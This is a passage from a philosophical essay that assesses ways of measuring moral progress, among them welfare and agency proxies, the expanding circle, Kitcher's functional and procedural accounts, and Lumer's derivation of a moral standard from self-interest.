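Richardson and colleagues look for standards that reasonable people can accept in good faith. They reject an index designed to be acceptable to as many people as possible, whatever their convictions, because many people hold repugnant views that an account of progress ought to challenge. They also reject an index that ignores what people believe, since people need to be able to embrace it as their own. They exclude racist views because these deny the equal dignity of human beings, but they call the exact boundary "a matter of judgment". *A Manifesto for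 Social Progress*, the panel's companion book by Fleurbaey, Bouin and colleagues, likewise rests its advice on "some basic assumptions of what a good society would be".

A defender of the strategy can reply that equal dignity is a much smaller assumption than a whole moral theory. People can accept it without deciding whether pleasure is the only good or whether lying is always wrong, and utilitarians, Kantians and many religious believers all accept some version of it. This seems right, so an index can avoid presupposing a contested moral theory, but it would still presuppose a contested moral claim, because the brutal perfectionist rejects equal dignity and may do so after careful thought.

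People who accept equal dignity can also still disagree about a good deal. A religious conservative may believe that all people matter equally and still regard easier divorce as a moral decline. A libertarian may believe the same and regard a tax that pays for other people's pensions as theft. Richardson and colleagues' test gives no obvious reason to exclude either view. If both were admitted, the index could not rank the rise of the welfare state or much of modern family law.

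The strict rule also causes problems when a theory is indifferent between two states. Suppose that one of the admitted theories gives animals no moral standing and that two states differ only in how farmers treat their pigs. The theory ranks neither state higher, so under the strict rule the index can't count kinder treatment as an improvement. The builder could adopt a weaker rule, on which one state is better than another if at least one theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. But a theorist who thinks that pigs don't matter might object to an index of moral progress that rises when pigs are treated better.

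Some philosophers would prefer to screen moral beliefs by how people came to hold them. The Blog of the APA describes one such argument, by Nicholas Smyth. Support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance rises with material security, education and access to information. These conditions help people learn mathematics and science, so perhaps they also help people form justified moral beliefs. As the post acknowledges, the argument will convince only people who accept the analogy between moral and scientific knowledge. It also applies better to the beliefs of whole populations than to philosophical theories. No test of education would exclude Nietzsche's perfectionism, for example, because he became a professor of classics at 24.

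### Whom the index has to persuade

Musschenga and Meynen reply differently. They concede that adherents of non-Western traditions might reject Macklin's principles, but think this needn't worry her because she seems to be writing for people in Western democracies. They say the same about Jamieson. An index meant for a narrower audience has to accommodate fewer theories.

For many purposes this is good enough. A Dutch minister who wants to show Dutch voters that the country's prisons have become more humane needn't convince people who think prisoners deserve to suffer, unless many voters think so.

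The reply helps Macklin less in her later work. In her 1999 book she judges practices in other cultures and holds that her principles apply to all of them. She judges the customs of women in a region where nearly everyone has undergone genital cutting, and these women aren't part of a Western audience. She can appeal to respect for persons, which she finds in most of the cultures she discusses. But Laurie and Grodin complain that she assumes the value of her universal principles and declines to argue with people who deny that such principles exist.

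An audience can also agree on a bad index. British slave traders in 1750 could have agreed on one that rewarded growth in their trade, and the people they enslaved would have had no say. The Blog of the APA raises the same worry about gay people in Nigeria, who might see their own emancipation as plain progress but be held "morally hostage" by the majority opinion of their society.

Musschenga and Meynen expect most Dutch people today to agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but doubt that the Dutch of that century would have agreed. A Calvinist preacher of the 1570s might have made an index that gave the most weight to fidelity to scripture, and ranked the modern Netherlands below that of his own time. If an index only had to persuade its intended audience, his would have been as good for his congregation as Macklin's is for her readers.

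## Using a proxy that every theory can accept

People who disagree about what makes a society morally better might still agree on a sign of moral improvement. Evans (2017), in *A Working Definition of Moral Progress*, sees almost no chance that philosophers will ever agree on what moral progress is. He suggests that they look for a proxy, a measurable property that tracks moral progress without being identical to it, and he proposes population welfare, meaning how well the people in a society are doing on average. An overlapping consensus on this proxy would not require anyone to give up their theory.

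### A proxy and a definition

Evans compares his proposal with how philosophers think about pain. Physicalists hold that pain is nothing over and above a state of the nervous system, and dualists deny this. But both accept that certain neural states reliably accompany pain in the actual world, so a dualist facing surgery wants anaesthetic as much as a physicalist does.

Evans himself points out that average welfare would rise if a disease killed the frail, or if a government killed everyone who was unhappy. Either case would refute a definition of moral progress as rising average welfare, but a proxy can have many exceptions and still be useful. Evans claims only that a lasting rise in average welfare is good evidence that a community is becoming "more like the kind we ought to bring about", which is his deliberately loose account of moral progress. He adds that we still need normative ethics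 to work out which ways of raising welfare are permissible.

Racial and gender equality in the United States improved over several decades while happiness, by some measures, stayed about the same. Evans therefore concedes that welfare may not always settle whether a particular society has progressed over a fairly short period, and he puts more trust in patterns across many populations. This matters a good deal for an index, because its builder usually wants to compare one society with itself at an earlier time.

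### Measuring welfare

Psychologists and economists measure welfare in three main ways. Some ask people to judge their lives as a whole. The Cantril Ladder, for instance, has people place themselves between 0, the worst possible life for them, and 10, the best. Others ask people how they feel at intervals during the day, or how they felt over the past day or two weeks. Both methods measure subjective well-being. A third group distrusts self-reports and measures what people are able to do and be. The United Nations' Human Development Index follows this approach and combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head.

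Evans thinks self-reports are better than their reputation suggests. People's answers are fairly stable over time, and they agree reasonably well with facial expressions, physiological measures and the opinions of friends. Still, he would rather combine several measures, and he likes a "dashboard" from the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank. It has nine components, including life satisfaction, vitality, supportive relationships, and trust and belonging.

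Joshanloo, Jovanović and Taylor (2019) analysed tens of subjective and objective indicators of countries' quality of life and found three distinct underlying factors. If these factors can move separately, anyone combining them into an index still needs weights before saying that overall welfare has risen.

### Why each theory is supposed to accept it

Utilitarians are the easiest to persuade, since for them more happiness is moral progress. Evans expects Aristotelian virtue ethicists to agree almost as readily. Aristotle held that a flourishing human life is one of virtuous activity, so a society with more flourishing people should also have more virtuous ones. Evans cites psychological studies in which happier people were more generous, more helpful and more willing to volunteer.

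Kantians are harder to persuade, because Kant denied that happiness is good without qualification and tied the moral worth of actions to duty. Evans replies that Kantians judge institutions as well as actions. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant called for the abolition of standing armies, and he evidently thought that a world without them would be morally better, whatever motives had led to it. If happier populations tend to have institutions that protect rights, a Kantian can treat rising welfare as evidence that institutions show more respect for people as ends in themselves, without thinking that welfare is what matters.

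Evans addresses contractualists and care ethicists together in one sentence. He sees no reason for them to object, because happier people fulfil more of the duties that most theories recognise. I think a contractualist would want more argument. Contractualists ask whether each person could accept a society's rules, and average happiness can rise while one group has a serious complaint. They might grant that higher average happiness usually goes with rules everyone could accept, but they would need empirical evidence, since their theory doesn't imply it.

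Evans doesn't expect everyone to agree. He mentions egoists, libertarians who recognise only duties not to interfere with others, and members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who believe the world would be better without humans.

### How strong is the link?

So for everyone except the utilitarian, the case depends on evidence that happier societies are also morally better in other ways. Evans reports that they have more trust, volunteering and support for democracy, as well as less corruption, fewer human rights violations and less intolerance of immigrants. Tov and Diener, in *The Well-Being of Nations*, found a similar pattern for trust, volunteering and democratic attitudes in the World Values Survey.

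Some of this agreement may come from the choice of measures. If the builder uses the dashboard that includes trust and belonging, a correlation between welfare and social trust is partly built in. The same is true of access to education with the Human Development Index.

For human rights, Evans relies on *Factors Predicting the Subjective Well-Being of Nations* (Diener, Diener and Diener, 1995), which compared 55 countries using four sets of surveys with more than 100,000 respondents in all. The table gives the main correlations, with the signs arranged so that a positive number means countries with more of one thing tend to have more of the other. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

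| National characteristic | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with income |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.59 | – |
| Human rights | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Equality | 0.48 | 0.84 |

A correlation of 0.48 is respectable, but differences in well-being account statistically for only about 23 per cent of the variation in rights (0.48 squared). The correlation also ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 depending on the survey used. When Diener and colleagues held the other characteristics in the table constant one at a time, the links between well-being and both rights and equality were no longer statistically significant. Only individualism still predicted well-being whichever characteristic was held constant.

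The result suggests that where a country has wealth without rights, or rights without wealth, reported well-being may track wealth. A rich autocracy is one example. But rights may still make a difference to happiness, because rich countries also tended to protect rights, and a sample of 55 can't easily separate the two influences. Even if rights had no effect, they could still serve as a proxy, since a proxy doesn't have to cause what it tracks.

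The last column of the table is more awkward for Evans, because income tracked both rights and equality considerably better than well-being did in these data. If a proxy only had to track rights and equality, national income would be the better choice, yet hardly anyone would want to call economic growth a measure of moral progress. Evans can answer that welfare also tracks generosity and trust, and that it matters morally in its own right. But the moral value of welfare is a reason to put it on a list of values, not to trust it as a proxy.

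### Agency as a rival proxy

Bina thinks welfare is the wrong proxy and agency is a better one. He defines agency as the ability to imagine different goals and courses of action, weigh the reasons for them, revise one's values in light of new information, and act on the result without being governed by habit or social pressure. A change can be progressive because it increases people's agency or because people used their agency to bring it about. In the clearest cases, such as the emancipation of women, both are true.

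Some of Bina's verdicts are surprising because they depend on what caused a change. Suppose everyone's well-being rises but nobody gains any agency. Bina denies that this was moral progress if it came about by luck, but says that it was if reformers deliberately raised the well-being of the worst off, for example through a welfare programme. The beneficiaries might be unable to tell the two cases apart.

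Deliberate action can't be enough for progress, though Bina at one point calls it sufficient. People deliberately promote authoritarian campaigns and prohibitionist laws that leave others with less freedom, and he rightly refuses to count these as progress. So deliberate action counts only when its results are acceptable, and he needs a further standard to say which results those are.

Bina accepts that agency and welfare usually rise together, and cites Evans for this. He disagrees with Evans mainly about what explains and justifies the verdict that a change is progress. He argues that any theory of moral progress needs an explicit standard for calling a change better and a theory of value to support that standard, and that without these we have only a theory of moral change.

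His main opponents here are the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think we should start from clear cases, such as the abolition of slavery, because we are surer of these than of any general theory. Bina objects that this amounts to inferring that something is good from the fact that most people think so. He also points out that when Kumar and Campbell call a change progressive if it is "rationally" driven, they bring in a normative standard after all. The second objection seems stronger to me, because someone who starts from the judgement that slavery was wrong is making a moral claim and needn't be inferring it from what most people think.

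Bina uses agency in two ways, however. He calls it a reliable proxy, but he also treats it as the fundamental value, from which equality and well-being get their value. A utilitarian could accept the first claim but would have to reject the second. When critics imagine a world of autonomous but miserable people, Bina replies mainly that such a world is unrealistic. This is a good defence of a proxy, which only has to work in the actual world, but a weaker defence of a claim about what is valuable in itself, which should hold in imaginary worlds too.

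### Checking a proxy against agreed cases

Researchers can test whether certain neural states correlate with pain by asking people whether they are in pain. Nobody can check for moral progress in a comparable way. To test welfare or agency as a proxy, we have to see whether it rose with changes we already regard as progress and fell with those we regard as decline, so the test presupposes a moral standard.

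Defending a proxy doesn't require a whole moral theory. A defender can appeal to cases on which the main theories agree, such as the abolition of slavery. That defence passes the shared-premise test, but not the strict one.

There is also a practical problem, because no survey recorded how well-being changed in the three cases of moral progress that Evans opens with and nearly everyone accepts: the outlawing of slavery, the beginning of women's suffrage and the defeat of Nazism. Psychologists began measuring well-being only in the 1950s. Researchers could use later cases, such as the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Swiss decision to let women vote in federal elections in 1971, or the end of apartheid in South Africa. Otherwise they have to compare different countries at one time, as Diener, Diener and Diener did, and assume that what distinguishes happy countries from unhappy ones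 also distinguishes a country's later state from its earlier one.

Even if a proxy passed, it would have been tested only on cases where the theories agree, such as abolition. We want a proxy mainly for cases where they disagree, and success with abolition is little evidence that it would work there.

### When the majority gains

Imagine a country where a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population and everyone rates their life at 6 out of 10. The government confiscates the minority's land, bars its members from the professions and hands the land and jobs to the majority. The majority's average rises to 6.5 and the minority's falls to 3. The new national average is

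0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.15,

so welfare has risen. In general, if p is the minority's share of the population, g the majority's average gain and l the minority's average loss, the national average rises whenever

(1 − p)g > pl.

The smaller the minority, the easier this is. If it made up 1 per cent of the population and its average fell from 6 to 0, the majority would need to gain only about 0.06 points each. If the government in the first example expelled the whole minority while the majority stayed at 6.5, the average among those left to answer the survey would be 6.5, so expulsion would score higher than persecution.

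Evans considers a related objection in which the richest people gain at the expense of the poorest. He thinks this is unlikely to raise the average, because extra resources do less for people who already have plenty. He is probably right about the very rich, but in the example a large majority each gain a little. He also replies that happier populations tend to have fewer exploitative institutions. This evidence is relevant, but it concerns countries in general and gives little help in judging this one.

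In a footnote, Evans discusses tracking only the welfare of the worst off, which would give the right answer here. He hesitates because any boundary, such as the bottom 5 or 10 per cent, seems arbitrary, and because the measure would miss improvements for people in the middle. It would also be less neutral, since a utilitarian who thought the majority's gains outweighed the minority's losses would object to ignoring those gains.

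Measuring agency instead of welfare wouldn't solve the problem, since average agency could rise in the same way if the majority gained new careers and opportunities. Bina adds that an increase in agency mustn't create or reinforce "excessive" inequality in agency. This handles the example, but we need a view about justice to know how much inequality is excessive.

### When animals pay

Suppose a country's egg producers move their hens from open yards into small cages. Eggs become cheaper, poor families eat better, and human welfare rises a little, but the hens are much worse off. The change counts as progress by Evans's proxy, which measures only human welfare. But classical utilitarians, who were supposed to be his most natural allies, also count animals' pain, and many of them would call the change a serious decline.

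Evans admits that his proposal involves some speciesism, and mentions the environmental cost of growing middle-class consumption in India and China. He could treat the hens as one of the exceptions that any proxy must tolerate, but this exception is large. According to figures that Bina cites, people slaughtered 8.36 billion land animals for meat in 1961 and 83.3 billion in 2022, while the human population grew from 3.06 to 8.09 billion. The number slaughtered per person each year therefore rose from about 2.7 to about 10.3. For anyone who gives much weight to farm animals, human welfare may have been a misleading proxy for most of the period in which psychologists have measured it.

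People who stop eating meat for moral reasons are exercising agency, so Bina counts their change of mind as partial progress even though the treatment of animals has got worse overall. He is less sure what an increase in agency would mean for animals. Many can plan and choose, but probably not in the reflective way that his definition requires. He also holds that if a natural catastrophe killed vast numbers of animals in a world without humans, it wouldn't be a regress of any kind, moral or otherwise. Someone who thinks that suffering is bad wherever it occurs will find this hard to accept.

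### Satisfaction with unjust conditions

People can get used to bad circumstances and lower their hopes to match what they can get. A woman whose family has never let her work or travel alone might rate her life 8 out of 10. If many people adapt this way, a survey could show high welfare in a deeply unjust society. It could also show falling welfare during a reform, as people begin to expect more than they have.

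Evans thinks researchers once exaggerated these effects. He cites *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016), which followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the deeper their poverty was, and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor.

This is good evidence that people don't simply get used to losing money. But these people became poor during the study and knew what they had lost, whereas the woman in the example has never had the freedom she lacks. Checking her answers against her friends' opinions doesn't help much either, since they may have grown up with the same expectations. Evans also remarks, more relevantly, that greater autonomy and equality raise well-being even in societies where people openly support oppressive hierarchies. If this holds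 widely, reported welfare would still rise when such a society became more just, although it might start from a misleadingly high level.

Bina imagines a kindly, non-violent form of slavery in which owners and enslaved people are all content, perhaps because they can see no alternative. A happiness survey would not detect anything wrong, but a good measure of agency should. However, Bina suggests measuring agency partly by asking people how autonomous they feel, and people who can see no alternative may also say that they chose their way of life. The measures of legal and political freedom he also suggests avoid this problem. Objective measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, help too, because they don't depend on whether people have come to accept their circumstances.

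### Reliable in most real cases

A defender of either proxy can grant all of this and say that a proxy needs to be right only most of the time. That is a fair answer to the imaginary case of contented slaves, but it assumes that the proxy is in fact right most of the time. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence so far supports only part of it.

Veenhoven (2009), in *Well-Being in Nations and Well-Being of Nations*, compared 92 countries in the early 2000s and found that people lived longer and happier lives where public institutions worked well. He concluded that there is no great conflict between individuals and society, "at least not at this moment", and noted that some past societies had prospered at their members' expense. Anyone comparing 1800 with 2000 would have to show that the link held in both periods. The link may also vary across cultures. In their review of the field, *Advances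 and Open Questions in the Science of Subjective Well-Being*, Diener, Lucas and Oishi (2018) report that many of the things associated with well-being depend on people's culture and values.

A better test would follow the same countries over several decades. Before looking at the welfare data, people from different moral traditions would list changes they all regarded as progress or decline. The list would have to include declines, because otherwise a proxy that always rose would appear perfect. Researchers would fix the measure and its weights in advance, then check how often it moved in the right direction and whether it did better than national income.

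They would also need to look at which cases the proxy gets wrong. Take an invented list of 70 improvements and 30 declines, in which welfare rose in 63 of the improvements and 12 of the declines. A rise in welfare would correctly indicate progress in 63 of 75 cases, or 84 per cent. But suppose that in ten of the declines a majority gained by violating a minority's rights, and that welfare rose in eight of those ten. The proxy would be wrong in four out of five such cases, yet a government that had confiscated a minority's land could truthfully cite the 84 per cent in its defence.

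## Criteria taken from the form, function or procedure of morality

Anyone who tests a proxy has to compare it with changes that people already accept as progress. Several philosophers have looked for a standard that doesn't depend on such a comparison. Some base it on whom morality protects, what morality is for, or how people arrive at moral rules. Christoph Lumer starts outside morality, with what is good for each individual.

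### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer described how moral concern has spread from family and tribe to larger groups, and argued that it should reach every being that can feel. An index built on this idea would record whom a society's rules protect. If the rules protected only men in 1900 but also protected women and farm animals in 2000, the society would rank higher in 2000. Whoever builds the index needn't say what makes a life go well or which acts are right.

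The comparison is simple only when the later circle contains everyone in the earlier one. If a revolutionary government frees the serfs and outlaws a religious minority, some people enter the circle and others leave it. Counting members would give an answer, but by that measure a government would also expand the circle if it began to protect a million hens and outlawed ten thousand people. To avoid that result, the index's builder has to decide how much a hen counts relative to a person.

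The builder also needs a view about who can belong to the circle. Lumer lists the right to abortion among the improvements in modern moral systems, but someone who thinks embryos have moral standing would say this right excluded them. Singer draws the boundary at the capacity to feel, while people who find value in all living things would include trees. The size of the circle doesn't determine which boundary is correct, so the builder needs a moral premise to draw one.

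Even people who agree on the boundary may doubt that a wider circle is always better. Lumer points out that the number of beings protected doesn't measure how well they fare. New members may acquire heavy duties along with their rights, or a hostile minority may attack them because of those rights. Conditions can also improve greatly for a group that was always inside the circle. Singer could agree with all of this. Lumer suspects that Singer regards the expanding circle as a real and good historical trend, but judges it good by a utilitarian standard. If so, the criterion of progress is utilitarian, and the expanding circle is a pattern that progress often follows.

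### More obligations, with more authority

*Morally We Roll Along* (Godlovitch 1997) develops the idea from a scene in the film *The Blues Brothers*, in which John Belushi's character asks a respectable father in an expensive restaurant to sell him the women of his family. Audiences laugh because they take it for granted that people aren't for sale. An offer to buy a human being was once ordinary business in Charleston, South Carolina, where the old slave auction house still stands.

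Godlovitch finds two kinds of growth in this change. Morality's domain widens as more beings come to count, so people accept more obligations. Those obligations also gain authority, and people let them override self-interest more often. He thinks either kind of growth might be progress by itself, but he calls a wider domain without more authority "limp" and says that more authority without a wider domain "arbitrarily plays favourites". Both kinds of growth reduce the range of things people may do simply because they want to. An index could therefore count the obligations a society recognises and record how often its members meet them when doing so conflicts with their self-interest.

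Dropped prohibitions are a problem for this measure, because each one would be a step backwards on a simple count of obligations. People once condemned lending at interest, masturbation, premarital sex, homosexuality and marriage between people of different races. Lumer counts the discovery that these things are harmless as progress, and Buchanan and Powell call dropping such prohibitions "de-moralization".

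Godlovitch could reply that when a country lifts its ban on interracial marriage, its citizens acquire a new obligation to leave such couples alone. But this obligation replaces an old one, so the total depends on how whoever builds the index counts them. He could also say that ending the ban widened the circle, since people whom the law had treated as inferior gained equal regard. That reply seems right for interracial marriage and homosexuality, but it doesn't work for masturbation, because nobody joined the circle when people stopped condemning it.

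Giving a moral code more authority is an improvement only if the code is good. An inquisitor who gives up wealth and sleep to hunt heretics lets morality, as he understands it, override his self-interest completely. Even a good code can have too much authority. Lumer argues that people who acted only for moral reasons would have to abandon their own projects. He adds that measuring the weight people give to morality leaves out efficiency. If a charity finds a cheaper vaccine, a donor who gives the same £100 as last year does more good without sacrificing more.

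Godlovitch can criticise a practice that is getting better at the wrong thing, because he distinguishes progress within a practice from the progressiveness of the practice as a whole. Engineers who design deadlier weapons make progress within weapons design, but the practice is fully progressive only if it also serves a higher one, and he ranks morality highest. This explains how we can condemn an efficient weapon on moral grounds, but not what makes a stricter morality an advance, because there is no higher practice to judge it by. Godlovitch fills the gap with personal autonomy and collective self-government, which he traces through Locke, Rousseau and Kant. These values give us grounds to condemn the inquisitor, but they are moral values, and someone who measures progress by fidelity to scripture would not rank them highest.

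### Morality as a remedy for failures of altruism

In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, a summary of his 2011 book, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) asks what problem morality was invented to solve. He calls an animal a psychological altruist when it adjusts its wishes, emotions and intentions to those it perceives in another, without expecting a later benefit. Chimpanzees and bonobos do this well enough to live in mixed groups, but they often fail and then need long sessions of grooming to restore peace.

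Kitcher thinks our ancestors had the same trouble and reduced it by agreeing on rules and learning to give themselves commands such as "Don't do that!" The first rules were probably about sharing and not starting fights. He doesn't claim to know how all of this happened. Much of his history is meant to show only that morality could have developed without divine revelation or the discovery of moral facts.

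Kitcher treats morality as a social technology. In his account, its original function was to remedy altruism failures, in which one member of a group doesn't respond to the plain wishes of another. Moral progress consists in performing morality's functions more thoroughly and efficiently. He thinks people can improve morality without a final goal, just as engineers can improve transport without knowing what a perfect vehicle would be. An index based on his account would rank a society higher as problems such as violence and hunger amid plenty became rarer.

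Kitcher's main historical example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did so and felt uneasy afterwards. Woolman's journal records no moment of discovery like the one when Wilhelm Röntgen saw a screen glow and discovered X-rays. He became certain that slavery was wrong only after long reflection, study of scripture and argument with its defenders. Kitcher suggests that if Woolman had an insight, it was that selling people could be seen as an altruism failure. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), an article in *Inquiry*, offers a simpler reading, that Woolman just came to see the sale of human beings as wrong. The article is right that this reading fits a devout Quaker better, though Kitcher's theory could still explain why the change was an improvement.

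A more serious objection is that an unjust code might perform morality's function very well. In a caste society, for example, priests might teach street sweepers that they earned their position in a previous life, and everyone might believe it and live without fighting. If the function of morality is to keep the peace, this code may do better than the morality of a quarrelsome democracy.

Kitcher can answer that the caste society is full of altruism failures even if nobody protests, because the upper castes ignore what the sweepers want. This is a good answer as long as the sweepers do want something better. But *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* finds two quite different accounts of the original problem in Kitcher's work, and the answer relies on the second. On the first account, the problem was the unpleasant consequences of limited altruism. Everyone has a selfish reason to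 avoid those, but a caste system may avoid them too. On the second, limited altruism was a problem in itself. This gives a reason to condemn the caste system, but it is already a moral judgement.

Buchanan and Powell make the related point that even if morality began as a way of coping with altruism failures, it still makes sense to ask whether coping with them is all that should matter morally. A perfectionist would say it isn't.

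Lumer also objects that Kitcher's criteria can conflict. He reads them as including success in competition with other groups, so a peaceful, prosperous and egalitarian society might do well on two criteria but fail the last if a better-armed neighbour destroyed it. In the summary of his book, however, Kitcher uses group success mainly to explain why some codes spread. He defines progress by how well morality performs its functions, and the objection has less force against that definition.

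### From function to equality

Kitcher's own criteria do conflict in another way. Rules about sharing encouraged people to divide up their work, which led to specialised roles and eventually to much richer ideas of a good life. Morality thus gained a further function, enlarging what people can do and become. But the new opportunities went mainly to some members of the group, and the resulting inequality interfered with morality's original function of responding to everyone. Transport engineers face a similar conflict when faster travel is less safe.

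In such cases Kitcher rejects both the rule that progress requires every function to be served at least as well as before and the rule that a gain in any one function is enough. People have to deliberate about which combination of gains and losses is better. He accepts that his account of progress is therefore "entangled with a normative stance".

His own stance is egalitarian. He proposes that people return to morality's original function and perform it for the whole human species. Members of an early band tried to meet one another's needs for food and safety, and he thinks people today should respond to a much wider range of wishes. His ideal is that everyone has a serious and equal opportunity for a worthwhile life, with a freely chosen project, some success in it and rewarding relationships.

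Kitcher gives two main arguments for this. First, people who discussed the matter with accurate information and mutual sympathy would arguably accept it. Second, he says that anyone who would ignore the wishes of whole classes of people must explain how morality could continue, since the only evident alternative is the tense social life of apes.

The history of Athens and Rome seems to meet the challenge. Both maintained elaborate moral codes for centuries while ignoring most of what their slaves wanted, and neither went back to living like chimpanzees. Kitcher may be right that neglect on a global scale is dangerous now, but a powerful state can often contain the danger. The argument from discussion is stronger, though it depends on rules of discussion that already favour equality.

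The original function also does not require anyone to include the whole species. A band could share food scrupulously among its members and still raid its neighbours. Kitcher adds a moral premise, as he openly acknowledges, when he puts the original function ahead of the later one and extends it to everybody. Because he believes that there are no moral experts, he presents the ideal as a proposal and asks that it fit with a method of discussion and a diagnosis of present problems. But other combinations of ideal, method and diagnosis can also fit together. For example, a brutal perfectionist could propose great works as the ideal, let acknowledged masters settle disputes, and diagnose too much comfort as the present problem.

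### Progress as solving problems

A simpler version of Kitcher's approach sets aside morality's original function and counts a society's solving its moral problems as progress. This has a practical advantage, because people often agree that something has gone wrong even when they can't agree on an ideal, and they can then check whether a reform fixed it.

But slaveholders had problems too. Enslaved people kept escaping from the American South, and in 1850 Congress tried to solve this problem for slaveholders with a law that required officials in free states to help return them. Anyone who denies that solving it would have been moral progress needs a view about whose problems count.

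The approach also makes it hard to compare distant periods. Kitcher means his idea of progress to apply to a society's next step, and he expects the goals to change along the way. Suppose the imaginary country loosens families' control over their members because people want more freedom. Later it finds that many people are lonely and restores the old controls. Each step addressed the most urgent problem of its time, but the country has ended up where it started. An index has to give the same score to the same state of affairs, so its builder can't simply add up the steps.

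In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher gives a stricter definition that could avoid this result. A change counts as progress only if people would keep it through an indefinite series of further justified changes. If the country was justified in restoring family control, loosening it wasn't progress. But nobody living between the two reforms could have known that, and we would likewise have to wait for the future to judge any present change.

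### When the right procedure makes a change progressive

In his 2021 book, Kitcher also says how a society should decide which problems count and what would solve them. He calls his method democratic contractualism. Someone brings a complaint, and the others consider whether it is urgent. If it is, they look for a response that everyone affected could endorse. Everyone who might be affected takes part with the best available information and treats the others with sympathy and as equals.

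Such a method could help us identify moral progress, or it could define what moral progress is, and Rawls's work on justice helps to separate these two roles. A criminal trial is meant to convict the guilty, but it can fail because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the trial. In a series of fair bets, no particular distribution of winnings is the correct one, so whatever distribution results is fair. On a view called pure proceduralism, moral progress resembles the bets. A change is progress because the right procedure produced it, and there is no independent standard by which the result could be wrong. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* reads Kitcher this way and uses his theory to test the view.

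A procedural index would record who took part in a society's moral decisions, what they knew and how they treated one another, rather than measuring poverty or liberty directly. By this measure, the abolition of slavery seems doubtful as moral progress, because enslaved people had very little say in the debates that Woolman and others began, which Kitcher describes as flawed. The natural remedy is to ask what people would endorse in an ideal conversation. Abolition would then clearly count as progress, because enslaved people would take part and would be very unlikely to agree to remain property.

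Kitcher's account is less helpful about the country that gained liberty and lost solidarity. He expects participants to adjust their preferences to one another's and, if they still disagree, to explain how they balance competing wishes. He allows that they may remain divided, and that different traditions may make kinds of progress that can't be measured on a common scale. Groups that disagree could then try out their own ways of living. This may be sensible advice for the country, but it doesn't produce a score for its moral progress.

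#### What justifies the procedure?

Kitcher tries to learn the right procedure from history. He takes the movements against slavery and for the rights of women and gay people, sets aside their faults, and extracts the form of conversation they approximated. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* points out that these movements may have had no common method. Even if they did, Kitcher has to judge that they were progressive before he can learn from them, and a historian who admired the Inquisition would extract a different procedure.

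The rules of the conversation also contain moral premises. An aristocrat who thinks peasants shouldn't decide how their betters live will reject the rule that participants treat one another as equals. In the earlier summary of his theory, Kitcher also calls a discussion defective if it relies on the existence of a divine lawgiver, and he excludes desires that conflict with agreed parts of existing moral practice. Someone who measures progress by obedience to God therefore couldn't defend that measure within the conversation. Kitcher may be right to exclude belief in a divine lawgiver as false, but he has to defend the exclusion on grounds from outside the conversation.

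A defender might say instead that the procedure is in everyone's interest, because people can pursue their plans more successfully in a society that settles disputes this way. People would then have a reason to follow it, much as they do with traffic rules. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* objects that this changes the subject from morality to prudence. If the defender replies that it is morally good for people's plans to succeed, the procedure depends on an outside standard after all.

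The article still treats pure proceduralism as an open possibility. It suggests that a shared moral practice might create moral facts, as shared practices create facts about money and marriage. Slavery was also an institution of this kind, since collective acceptance and law made one person the property of another. A proceduralist would have to explain why the procedure that creates moral facts must include the enslaved, and equality is again the obvious reason.

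#### When nobody complains

The procedure starts with a complaint, so, like a happiness survey, it can miss injustices that people have got used to. If a society bars women from studying or working outside the home, and every woman there thinks this appropriate, nobody complains about the restriction and the procedure never considers it.

Better information would solve part of the problem. If women accept the restriction because they have been told that their minds can't cope with mathematics, well-informed participants would know that this is false. But some women might know all the facts and still prefer the role they grew up with. Kitcher says that societies should review such restrictions periodically, even without complaints. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* finds no basis for this duty within the procedure, and favours dropping the idea that people must make moral progress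 when nobody has raised a problem. That position is consistent, but it has the serious drawback that an index built on it would record no fault in the society as long as its women remained content.

### From self-interest to morality

Lumer accepts that a standard of moral progress has to be moral, but he tries to derive it from premises that aren't. He gives the argument in outline and leaves the details to other works. It runs roughly as follows:

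1. People choose between actions by comparing consequences that they want or want to avoid.
2. Each person benefits if the community shares a standard for resolving conflicts of interest and planning common projects.
3. To do this job, the standard must value the same things in roughly the same way for everyone, motivate people, and not rely on moral beliefs they already hold.
4. Ordinary self-interest can't provide such a standard, because my pain matters chiefly to me and yours to you.
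5. People's expected feelings of empathy for strangers may be roughly the same, so these can provide it.
6. People react more strongly to others' suffering than to their happiness, so the standard gives extra weight to gains for the worse off.
7. Moral progress is improvement by this standard.

Lumer's argument isn't circular, because he derives the moral standard before using it to judge history, and the derivation relies on prudential value. He also answers the philosopher Hans Albert, who held that any justification must go on for ever, be circular or stop at an arbitrary point. Lumer stops at the way people make simple choices. He doesn't try to justify this starting point, but argues that it isn't arbitrary, because evolution has made it a fixed part of human decision-making.

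That is a reasonable place to begin an account of self-interest, but it is harder to see why everyone would have a selfish reason to accept the same standard. A rich slaveholder would benefit from rules that settled his disputes with other slaveholders. Rules that gave equal weight to the people he enslaved would cost him his fortune, and Lumer concedes that empathy makes up only a small part of what people want for themselves. He has a prudential reason to include people whose cooperation he needs or whose resistance he fears, but he may have none to include people he can control by force. A requirement to include them anyway is a moral premise.

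Empathy raises the same difficulty. Many slaveholders probably felt much less for an enslaved stranger than for a free one. If Lumer uses their actual feelings, the standard gives less weight to enslaved people. If he corrects those feelings, he needs a reason, and the most obvious one is that everyone's suffering matters equally. He could reply that enslaved people would reject a biased standard, so the whole community wouldn't share it. But this reply works only if enslaved people already belong to the community whose agreement matters.

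Lumer has a fair reason for basing the standard on empathy rather than on anger at injustice, which people can also feel on behalf of strangers. Such anger usually depends on moral beliefs, and he wants a standard that doesn't. But the resulting standard measures only well-being, and giving extra weight to the worse off may not be enough to protect a minority.

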